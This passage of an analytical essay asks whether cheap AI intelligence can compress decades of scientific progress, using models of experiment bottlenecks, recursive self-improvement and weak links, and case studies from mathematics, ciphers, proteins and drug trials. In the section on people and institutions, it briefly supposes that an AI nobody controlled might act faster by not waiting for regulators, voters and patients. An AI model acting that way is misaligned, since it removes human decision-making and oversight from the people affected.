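Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, has proposed a further limit called the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from material in which people have already divided the world into concepts, such as force or cause. Lerchner hypothesizes that computation alone can recombine these concepts but cannot discover fundamentally new ones, because discovering them requires an agent with experience of the physical world. If he is right, a model's advantage over people might come only from its speed and memory.

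The report illustrates this with a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only the science known before Newton included in that text. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. They are probably right, but people with only that text could not have done it either, because the theory took more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements.

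Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a similar point about Archimedes, who was as brilliant as later scientists but lacked algebraic notation, detailed planetary records, and the experiments that led to relativity. Both examples show that thinkers need evidence and earlier ideas, but not that machines are worse than people at turning evidence into new concepts.

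AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't settle which limits would remain. AI found methods that human experts had missed, but people had already posed the questions and set the rules. Fortnow still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits that less than five years earlier he didn't foresee AI finding proofs at all, so it's hard to know how much weight to give his doubt.

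Even if the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways past it. Very large groups of AI systems might together outperform human experts without any one of them being a genius, and new training methods might let systems form concepts from direct contact with the world. The barrier is therefore mainly a reason to doubt premise 2 under current methods. But a system that formed its own concepts would still have to test them against reality, a requirement Genewein and colleagues call the "embodied bottleneck".

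### Experiments that take time

An AI system might propose a new biological mechanism in seconds and then have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Luuk, who works at Pfizer, notes that making a candidate drug takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. In physics, too, confirming a prediction can take decades. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters detected it in 2012.

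Luuk's model, published in November 2026, calculates how much a better choice of experiments could speed up research. A researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are productive. With probability β the researcher picks the best one available, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that the next test is productive is then β + (1 − β)r. Since every test takes equally long, whoever chose it, the better researcher is faster by the factor

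M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

where β₁ describes the better researcher and β₂ the other. Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and a tenth of the hypotheses are productive. The numerator is 0.91 and the denominator 0.19, so the superintelligence is about 4.8 times as fast. If every hypothesis were productive, choosing well would bring no gain. As productive ones become rarer, M rises towards 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, but never passes it.

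Luuk also ran simulations in which agents searched 100 linked hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Most settings included dead ends, up to 900 of them. Across six settings, the agent with β = 0.9 finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the agent with β = 0.1. A perfect chooser needed 902 time units in a physical setting and 9.4 in a digital one, almost entirely because Luuk set each physical test to take 100 units and each digital test to take one. In both settings, the perfect chooser took about as long as nine tests.

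The ninefold ceiling also depends on the inputs, including β, which nobody has measured for real scientists. When Luuk gave the weaker agent a β of 0.009, the speed-up in the physical setting was 55-fold. Even an 8.9-fold speed-up would be a great gain, shortening a fifty-year research programme to less than six years.

Luuk's most important assumption is that intelligence cannot shorten or replace a test. Luuk acknowledges that this is the model's strongest commitment and lists ways it could fail. A superintelligence might design one experiment that tests many hypotheses at once, find a quick measurement that stands in for a slow one, build a better instrument, or develop a theory that makes some tests unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect more capable AI to need fewer experiments, and where a good simulator exists, computation can replace some of them. Luuk replies that researchers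 would first have to validate each new method with slow experiments, but accepts that later tests could be much faster.

How much this reply helps depends on how often researchers can reuse the method. Suppose a programme needs nine tests of 100 days each. If a new method takes 300 days to validate and cuts each test to ten days, the total falls from 900 days to 390. With 90 tests, it falls from 9,000 days to 1,200. Validation takes 300 days in both cases, so it matters less as the number of tests grows.

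Some tests are hard to shorten this way because researchers want to know what happens after a long delay. If a drug's side effects appear only in the fourth year, a one-year trial will miss them, even with five times as many patients. A simulation could reveal them earlier only if it modelled the relevant biology accurately enough. Genewein and colleagues include living organisms, economies and societies among the systems that may be too complex to simulate with sufficient precision. Premise 3 is therefore much more likely to hold for mathematics and software than for medicine.

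Rules made by people can slow research as well. When Luuk added ten steps that needed authorisation to the digital setting, each taking 20 times as long as an ordinary test, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. People may have good reasons to keep such a rule, but where it is the binding limit, a more intelligent system gains little unless they agree to change it.

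## How fast could progress go once thinking is cheap?

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software are already cutting the computing cost of a given AI task by a factor of at least four each year. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 250,000 dollars in six years and just under 1,000 dollars in ten.

For progress to come "quickly," as Tegmark puts it, the price of thinking has to fall, but AI also has to keep getting better at working things out (premise 2), and a shortage of thinking has to be what holds progress back (premise 1). Researchers have built mathematical models of both premises, and the results depend heavily on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

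### When AI improves AI

Designing AI is intellectual work, so better AI could speed up its own development. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which researchers now usually call recursive self-improvement. Many models of it start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how strongly current capability speeds up further improvement. Doubling A doubles the rate if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1. The table shows what happens when A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year.

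| r | Kind of growth | A after 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.95 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.6 | 148 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2 | 20 | Infinite after 2 years |

With r = 2, the first doubling takes a year, the next six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Mathematicians call the point where the curve reaches infinity a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach it. Something would interrupt the growth first, but the curve could still fit well over a very large range of capability.

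Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Both effects lower r. Economists measure duplication with a number λ, which is 1 if doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress, and lower if the rate rises by less. Another number, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For AI that improves its own efficiency on a fixed stock of computers, Ord derives r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is larger than β, which means that each gain in efficiency speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

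Most inventions that help their own inventors don't come close to causing sustained acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful commercial plain-paper copier. It saved time for researchers, including the Xerox engineers designing the next copier, but the effect faded almost at once. The gains from AI research could also fade if one generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that generation then found only a 1.5-fold gain. In past software research, though, doubling the effort has generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI research would keep accelerating.

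### Faster than exponential, but finite

The standard equation makes the possibilities look starker than they are. If r is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this is a consequence of writing the growth rate as a power of A. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A ln A

The nth doubling of A then takes roughly 1/n years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so A stays finite on every date, though it eventually overtakes every exponential. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 3 × 10¹⁶ after four. Ord thinks this growth could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they learned from one another.

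His more important result is that A stays finite at any given date if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A, however large.

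A true singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Over those cycles, A must also grow without bound, but the gain per cycle doesn't have to increase. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve. Their first doubling of computing speed takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

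If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 46.5 months in total and each later one takes a month. Speed then multiplies by 4,096 every year but never becomes infinite. The difference between this growth and infinite growth hardly matters for Tegmark's claim.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times, the time each cycle of improvement takes, can get arbitrarily close to zero. Engineers might need decades to replace today's most advanced method of printing chips, and months to design a better way of training a model. A system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI took over research and shortened the cycles, then settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off.

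The level at which intelligence stops rising matters more for premise 2 than the shape of the curve. Ord lists several things that could stop the rise well below the best possible intelligence, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data and the AI that started the process. Even a measure that reached infinity might mean little. If A is the average time between a system's mistakes on some kind of task, an infinite value means only that the system always gets that kind of task right.

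*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also finds that the development cycle limits the speed of progress. The paper defines a number R, which compares how much an AI improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder the next improvement has become. If R is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from cycle to cycle, and if it is below 1, they fade. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes a year, those effects can grow by at most 50% a year, however much research the developers do within each cycle.

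Burtsev adds that AI can progress quickly even when R is below 1, because companies spend more on computers and staff. Fast progress alone therefore does not show that AI is driving its own improvement. He also expects R to fall as the good ideas in a line of research run out, which could end a period of self-amplifying growth until someone finds a new approach.

### The tasks that remain

Speeding up one part of a job can't make the whole job take less time than the remaining parts. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, and no vehicle could get it below an hour.

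The hour in the shop is a weak link, a task that limits total output because doing more of the other tasks can't make up for it. The economist Charles Jones has applied this idea to AI, most recently in a 2026 paper with Christopher Tonetti on how weak links "tame the growth explosion". It is closely related to the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while factories produce far more per worker. Wages rise across the economy, so live music becomes expensive compared with manufactured goods. Similarly, if AI makes most research tasks almost free, the tasks that still need people will account for most of the cost and determine how fast research goes.

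Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a model very similar to Jones's to calculate how much this matters in AI research. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and a fixed human workforce L has to do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power to run the AI, research capacity is at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The number σ, which is below 1 here, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, no substitution is possible. Travel takes up two-thirds of the shopping trip, so α = 2/3, and with σ = 0 the formula gives a maximum speed-up of three.

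The formula is easiest to follow at σ = 0.5, when research capacity is the harmonic mean of the effort on each task. The harmonic mean is one divided by the average of the reciprocals. If AI does half the tasks with unlimited effort, the reciprocal for that half is zero. The human researchers all move to the other half, which doubles the effort per task there from 1 to 2, so the reciprocal is 1/2. The average over all tasks is then 1/4, and research capacity is four times what it was. If AI does 90% of the tasks, people put ten times the effort into each remaining task, the average is 1/100, and capacity rises 100-fold.

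| σ | AI does 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.61 | 6 times | 370 times | 130,000 times |
| 0.83 | 59 times | 760,000 times | 580 billion times |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as his main estimate of σ and treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. Across that range, the ceiling at 90% automation rises from ten times to 760,000 times. So under the formula, weak links impose a ceiling, but not necessarily a low one.

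Actual research capacity could also be far below the ceiling. At σ = 0.5 and 90% automation, AI labour equal to ten human workforces would raise capacity only 11-fold. Raising it more than 90-fold would take AI labour equal to about a thousand human workforces.

The share of tasks that AI can do is also rising. Tadepalli therefore asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more computers or human researchers. For that to happen, AI would have to take over human tasks fast enough that the remaining ones don't slow progress. It would also have to do more research per computer, because otherwise the same amount of AI labour would be spread over more tasks.

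For each requirement, he estimates how many doublings researchers get when they double the total research done so far. That number has to be above 1 for acceleration to last. He estimates that the ceiling set by the human bottleneck doubles 3.45 times (range 0.60 to 8.22) and that efficiency doubles 1.07 times (range 0.45 to 2.52). When he drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the plausible ranges, AI met both requirements in 49% of them. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations, so on these estimates it is a likelier obstacle than people are.

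Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure is close to the even chance that MacAskill and Moorhouse give, but the agreement adds little evidence because both analyses draw on some of the same studies of software progress. The rate at which AI gets more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

Tadepalli's calculation also leaves out computing power for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so an explosion could be less likely than the calculation implies. But he also leaves out full automation and AI that chooses research directions better than the best human researchers, and either could make an explosion more likely. In his model, an explosion means that A reaches infinity in finite time. By Ord's argument, this is better understood as a period of accelerating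 growth that ends when development cycles can't get any shorter.

### How much of AI research AI already does

Tadepalli's estimate for the human bottleneck relies on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of software and research tasks by how long they take skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that this length was doubling about every seven months. According to METR's 2026 figures, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or a little over four months.

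Tadepalli turns this into a share of research by assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none above it. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of that limit automates about 60% of the work people still do. If people did half of all AI research today, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. With other plausible values, a doubling automates between 30% and 73% of the remaining work.

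But the length of a task is only one of the things that make research hard. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that tests have clear problems and quick feedback, while researchers have to choose which problems to work on, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. Ord notes that METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours. Even a system that could do such tasks without limit might lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and lacking either could hold back its research.

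AI companies have better information about their own research but publish little of it in a comparable form. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces most of the code at the leading AI companies, when four years earlier it could hardly program at all. That is strong evidence that AI can take over a large part of the work, but it doesn't show that research has sped up by a similar amount. If writing code made up half of AI research, unlimited free code would raise research capacity at most fourfold at σ = 0.5.

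Researchers at Anthropic came closer to measuring α itself. According to Tadepalli, they sorted the company's work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only overall shares, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings for each task. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". They don't know when obstacles will start to slow it, and they recommend tracking it with published measurements.

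### A century in a decade

Better AI fulfils Tegmark's promise only if it also speeds up research outside AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do grows at least 25-fold a year, because the software gets about ten times as efficient and the computing power to run it grows 2.5-fold. AI's contribution is still small, but once it matched that of all human researchers, total research effort would start growing far faster than it ever has.

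A tenfold speed-up in progress takes much more than ten times the effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for duplicated work and for new ideas becoming harder to find, using an equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, values from studies of the whole economy. On these values, progress at ten times the usual rate takes 21.5 times the effort at first. Sustaining that rate for ten years requires effort to grow by another 40% each year, for a total rise of about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI doesn't accelerate its own development and training runs stop growing, but AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. That would bring more than 300 years of progress.

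This figure assumes that thinking is the only input. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and physical work would slow progress, and they also consider a formula in which its rate depends only on the logarithm of research effort. With their estimate of how progress responds to extra effort today, multiplying effort by M multiplies the rate by

1 + 0.75 ln M

Progress at ten times the present rate then requires about 160,000 times the effort. In the conservative scenario, progress averages seven times the present rate, which amounts to about 70 years of progress in ten years. That is still an enormous change, though the formula favors faster progress in one respect because it drops the assumption that ideas get harder to find.

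Weak links would limit progress more severely because they set a ceiling on it. If Tadepalli's formula applied to all research, with σ = 0.5, a 600-fold rise in capacity would require AI to do about 96% of the tasks, including the physical ones. At σ = 0, it would have to do 99.8%. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so slow fields don't hold back the total. This reasonably defends their claim about a century of progress, but it doesn't help someone waiting for a result in a slow field.

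Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes a similar prediction for biology and medicine. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much it would help with different tasks. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares the problem to an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much.

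Amodei lists five things that limit what more intelligence can do, which the interactive page *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* summarises:

- Experiments take time, because cells, animals and machines work at their own speed.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected and that thinking can't supply.
- Some systems are so complex that even a very intelligent mind would struggle to predict them.
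- People may resist a change, or a law may require their involvement.
- The laws of physics rule some things out completely.

He still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and he thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system it uses since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

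CRISPR is good evidence for premise 1, since for much of that time the missing ingredient seems to have been an idea. But the example was chosen with hindsight. Nobody knows how many similar discoveries could be made from existing knowledge, and how many require new measurements. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* points out that even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, hundreds of genes have unknown functions. It recommends faster experiments and better measuring tools.

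Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times however clever they are. His tenfold estimate is close to the roughly ninefold limit that Luuk's model of experiments gives with its main settings, although those settings are illustrative. Amodei also expects AI self-improvement to matter less than many people think, because other obstacles would soon limit what the extra intelligence could do.

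### Robots and factories

AI might remove some of the physical obstacles as well. In a forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter argues that human-like robots could make real-world experiments at least ten times as fast as they are with human hands. Another objects that Amodei assumes AI will stay only a little smarter than the best people. This commenter argues that humanity would put far more intellectual work into each obstacle than it has ever put into any subject, and doesn't see how anyone can be confident that no way around it would be found.

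Robots would help most where people cause the delay. Suppose an experiment takes 60 days, with 50 spent waiting for staff and equipment and ten waiting for cells to grow. Robots that made the wait for staff and equipment ten times shorter would cut the total to 15 days, but even perfect robots couldn't get it below ten. As Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* puts it, "Cells don’t divide instantaneously, and mice need time to reproduce." A laboratory with more robots could run thousands of experiments side by side, but that helps only if researchers don't need the result of one experiment to design the next.

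*If Anyone Builds It* replies, as Luuk's critics do, that a more intelligent researcher would also learn more from each experiment. How much more depends on how much today's researchers overlook in their data, and neither side has a good estimate of that.

Somebody also has to build the robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to lead to an explosive expansion of industry, and factories that could make more factories would create another feedback loop. Its speed would depend on Ord's generation time, which here is the time a set of robots and factories takes to copy itself. If copying took a year, the set would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. If it took three months, the same growth would take two and a half years. Mines, power stations and chip plants would have to be part of the loop, because anything that people still had to supply at the old rate would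 limit growth.

### People and institutions

Even unlimited robots wouldn't settle disagreements between people. The Marginal Revolution post agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, on the grounds that human imperfections and current laws and institutions constrain it more than Amodei thinks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Genewein and colleagues take this possibility seriously. If it is right, even human-level AI might have effects that are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

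Fukuyama rejects premise 1 for economic growth, writing that insufficient intelligence is "simply not" the binding constraint. His example is clean water in the cities of poor countries. Engineers already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear losing their jobs, businesses don't want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some places, armed groups resell water and will use violence to protect their trade.

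The example shows that technical knowledge isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence can't help, because a good plan might compensate the workers, lower the cost or avoid digging up the streets. Fukuyama concedes that a superintelligence might understand these problems, but says it would have "no way of overcoming them". Bourgon would disagree, because he counts persuasion and strategy as part of intelligence. Both could be right about different cities, since some opponents want a better deal and others profit too much from the present arrangement to accept any offer.

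Human decisions might also get worse as everything else sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century while awake for one hour and 40 minutes a day. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. They think AI advisers might help significantly, but that the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still limit good decision-making.

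This limit depends partly on premise 4. Amodei writes that many things can't be done without breaking laws or harming people, and that an AI with the right aims wouldn't want to do them. Such an AI would have to wait for regulators, voters and patients to decide, even if it could act without them. An AI that nobody controlled might move faster because it wouldn't wait for their decisions.

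## Where has AI already lifted a limit, and where has something else held?

By the end of 2026, AI had solved problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century, while new medicines still took years to reach patients. Comparing fields is a way to test premise 1, because adding AI should bring quick results only in fields where intelligence was the binding limit.

### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

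ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

The zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number x, and Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is wrong by less than

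√x × ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and the error there is at most 1.8 × 10¹⁰, or about one part in 120 million.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and Claude supplied much of the technical argument. The proof was published as 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

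Nobody had to read all those lines to know the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is short. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker went through the full proof in under 28 minutes.

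The proof surprised most forecasters. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had said that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis. Williams recounts that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

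This is strong evidence for premise 1 in mathematics. The proof required only computing power and the right argument. It is less clear that people needed AI to find such an argument. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written, without AI, a 940-page manuscript towards a different proof, but he says it is far from ready and has many problems (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

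AI companies choose which successes to announce, so a list of solved problems might contain mainly those that happened to suit AI. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI founder who has long warned about advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously capable AI.

OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the company wrote out its results in Lean. But P versus NP, another Millennium problem, remains open, even though a computer could check a proof of it as easily as it checked Alpöge's. Easy checking helps, but a person or an AI still has to find the proof.

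People also don't yet understand the Riemann proof well enough to use its ideas elsewhere. Computers established in a day that the theorem is true, but people will need months to learn why. Five days after the proof's release, a team at Anthropic cut it to about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version passed every check. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove.

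### Old ciphers

In 1809 Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, received a coded letter that nobody fully read for the next 217 years. In the autumn of 2026 an engineer, Carter Church, gave a blurry scan of it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which deciphered it in six hours. Church needed to learn very little about code-breaking for the task. The scan came from a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), so the text had been in print for 57 years.

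Deciphering the letter didn't require genius. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) estimates that the work might have taken a person weeks without digital tools. Church said historians had more important problems to solve, and that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". The limit was how much skilled attention was available, and AI can ease that limit even where it is no cleverer than an expert.

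Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. He expects some of the others to hold out for years because there is too little relevant data. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much text a code-breaker needs:

n = log₂ K / D

Here K is the number of possible keys and D is the redundancy of the language, about 3.2 bits per letter in English. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, so n is about 28 letters. With a much shorter message, several keys can produce sensible text, and no amount of thought can show which key is right.

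Short ciphers are also harder to check. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) reported that a Claude model had solved a two-line, 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. He thought this fitted AI's strength at searching and testing. A reader replied with a link to a document that disputes the solution.

Reading some historical texts takes new measurements as well as thought. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD turned the Herculaneum scrolls to charcoal, and unrolling them could destroy them. Researchers in Italy announced in June 2026 that they had virtually unrolled a complete scroll for the first time, using X-ray scans and AI. Even a much better AI could not have read the scroll without the scans.

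### Protein shapes

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is an earlier case of AI removing a limit in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that AlphaFold's typical error in a blind test was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

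AlphaFold learned from roughly 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already measured. The intelligence was valuable partly because decades of experiments had supplied the data.

In medicine, AlphaFold has mainly sped up the early stage of drug discovery. Ren, Ding and colleagues, in *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* (2023), used a predicted shape to look for molecules that bind to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer whose shape nobody had measured. They found one within 30 days, after making only seven compounds. But a protein's shape doesn't show whether a molecule that binds to it is poisonous, will reach the right tissue, or will have any effect on the disease.

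### One drug from start to finish

Rentosertib has gone further in development than most drugs found with AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed the drug, used one AI system to identify the protein TNIK as a cause of the scarring and another to design a molecule that blocks TNIK.

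The figures in the first two rows below come from the medical publication AJMC. The third row starts in April 2023, when Insilico launched its Phase II trial in China, according to the trade publication GEN. The last row gives the lead investigator's estimate from the September announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026) that it had treated the first Phase III patient.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Start of the search to choice of a drug candidate | 18 months |
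| Candidate to the end of the first human tests | 12 months |
| Start of Phase II to first patient in Phase III | about 3 years and 5 months |
| First patient in Phase III to approval, if all goes well | 3 to 4 years |

Insilico says choosing a candidate usually takes two and a half to four years. By that measure, AI saved between one and two and a half years, though nobody knows how long a conventional team would have needed for this drug. The stages in the table add up to about nine or ten years. Even if AI had designed rentosertib in a day, patients would get it only 18 months sooner.

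Biology explains only part of the remaining time. Patients in the Phase II trial in China took the drug for 12 weeks, but the whole stage lasted more than three years. Insilico had to recruit 71 patients across 22 hospitals and clinics, analyse the results and prepare the next trial. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company saved time by skipping a larger Phase II trial in China. That saving came from a decision about testing, not from AI's skill at designing molecules.

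Skipping Phase III as well would be much riskier. In Phase II, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and with groups this small, a few unusual patients can change the average a lot. If Phase III divides its 320 patients equally, each group will have about nine times as many people and a third of the random error, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. The trial will also follow patients for 52 weeks, long enough to see whether the benefit lasts.

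Insilico's other projects suggest that the bottleneck is moving from design to testing. The company has chosen 31 drug candidates, of which 13 have permission for human trials and only rentosertib has reached Phase III. Many of the others are recent, which partly explains the numbers. But if the company designs drugs faster than it can test them, untested candidates will pile up.

### Robots

In robotics, results are easy to check, since anyone can see whether a part is in the right box, but each attempt on a real robot takes time and may break something. Practice in simulation is much faster, but a simulated robot has no worn joints or flat batteries, so a skill learned there may fail on a real machine.

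Long jobs also require each step to be very reliable. If a robot does a 20-step job and each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99.9% per step, that rises to 98%.

### The economy

If AI were lifting limits across the economy, workers should eventually produce more per hour. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses has grown about 2% a year on average since the late 1940s.

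We can't tell from a single year's growth how much AI contributed, because we don't know what growth would have been without it. If AI makes people 20% more productive during a tenth of their working hours, output per hour rises by 2%. Spread over four years, that is half a percentage point a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

Productivity statistics can also miss gains while companies are still adapting. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that companies adopting a new technology spend many hours on training and redesigning their work. The statistics include those hours but not most of the know-how they create, so productivity looks too low at first and too high later, when the know-how raises output. Some of AI's greatest successes also add almost nothing to economic output, as would be true of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

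### Why cheap checking matters

AI has gone furthest where people can check a result quickly and cheaply.

| Field | What counts as success | Time needed to check | AI's results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer accepts every step | Minutes to hours | Solved problems that experts expected to last decades |
| Old ciphers | The text makes sense and fits the history | Hours to days | Solved most of one well-known list |
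| Medicine | Patients do better than on a placebo | Months to years | Faster design, slow trials |
| Whole economy | Output rises more than it would have without AI | Years, with no clean comparison | Hard to separate from ordinary growth |

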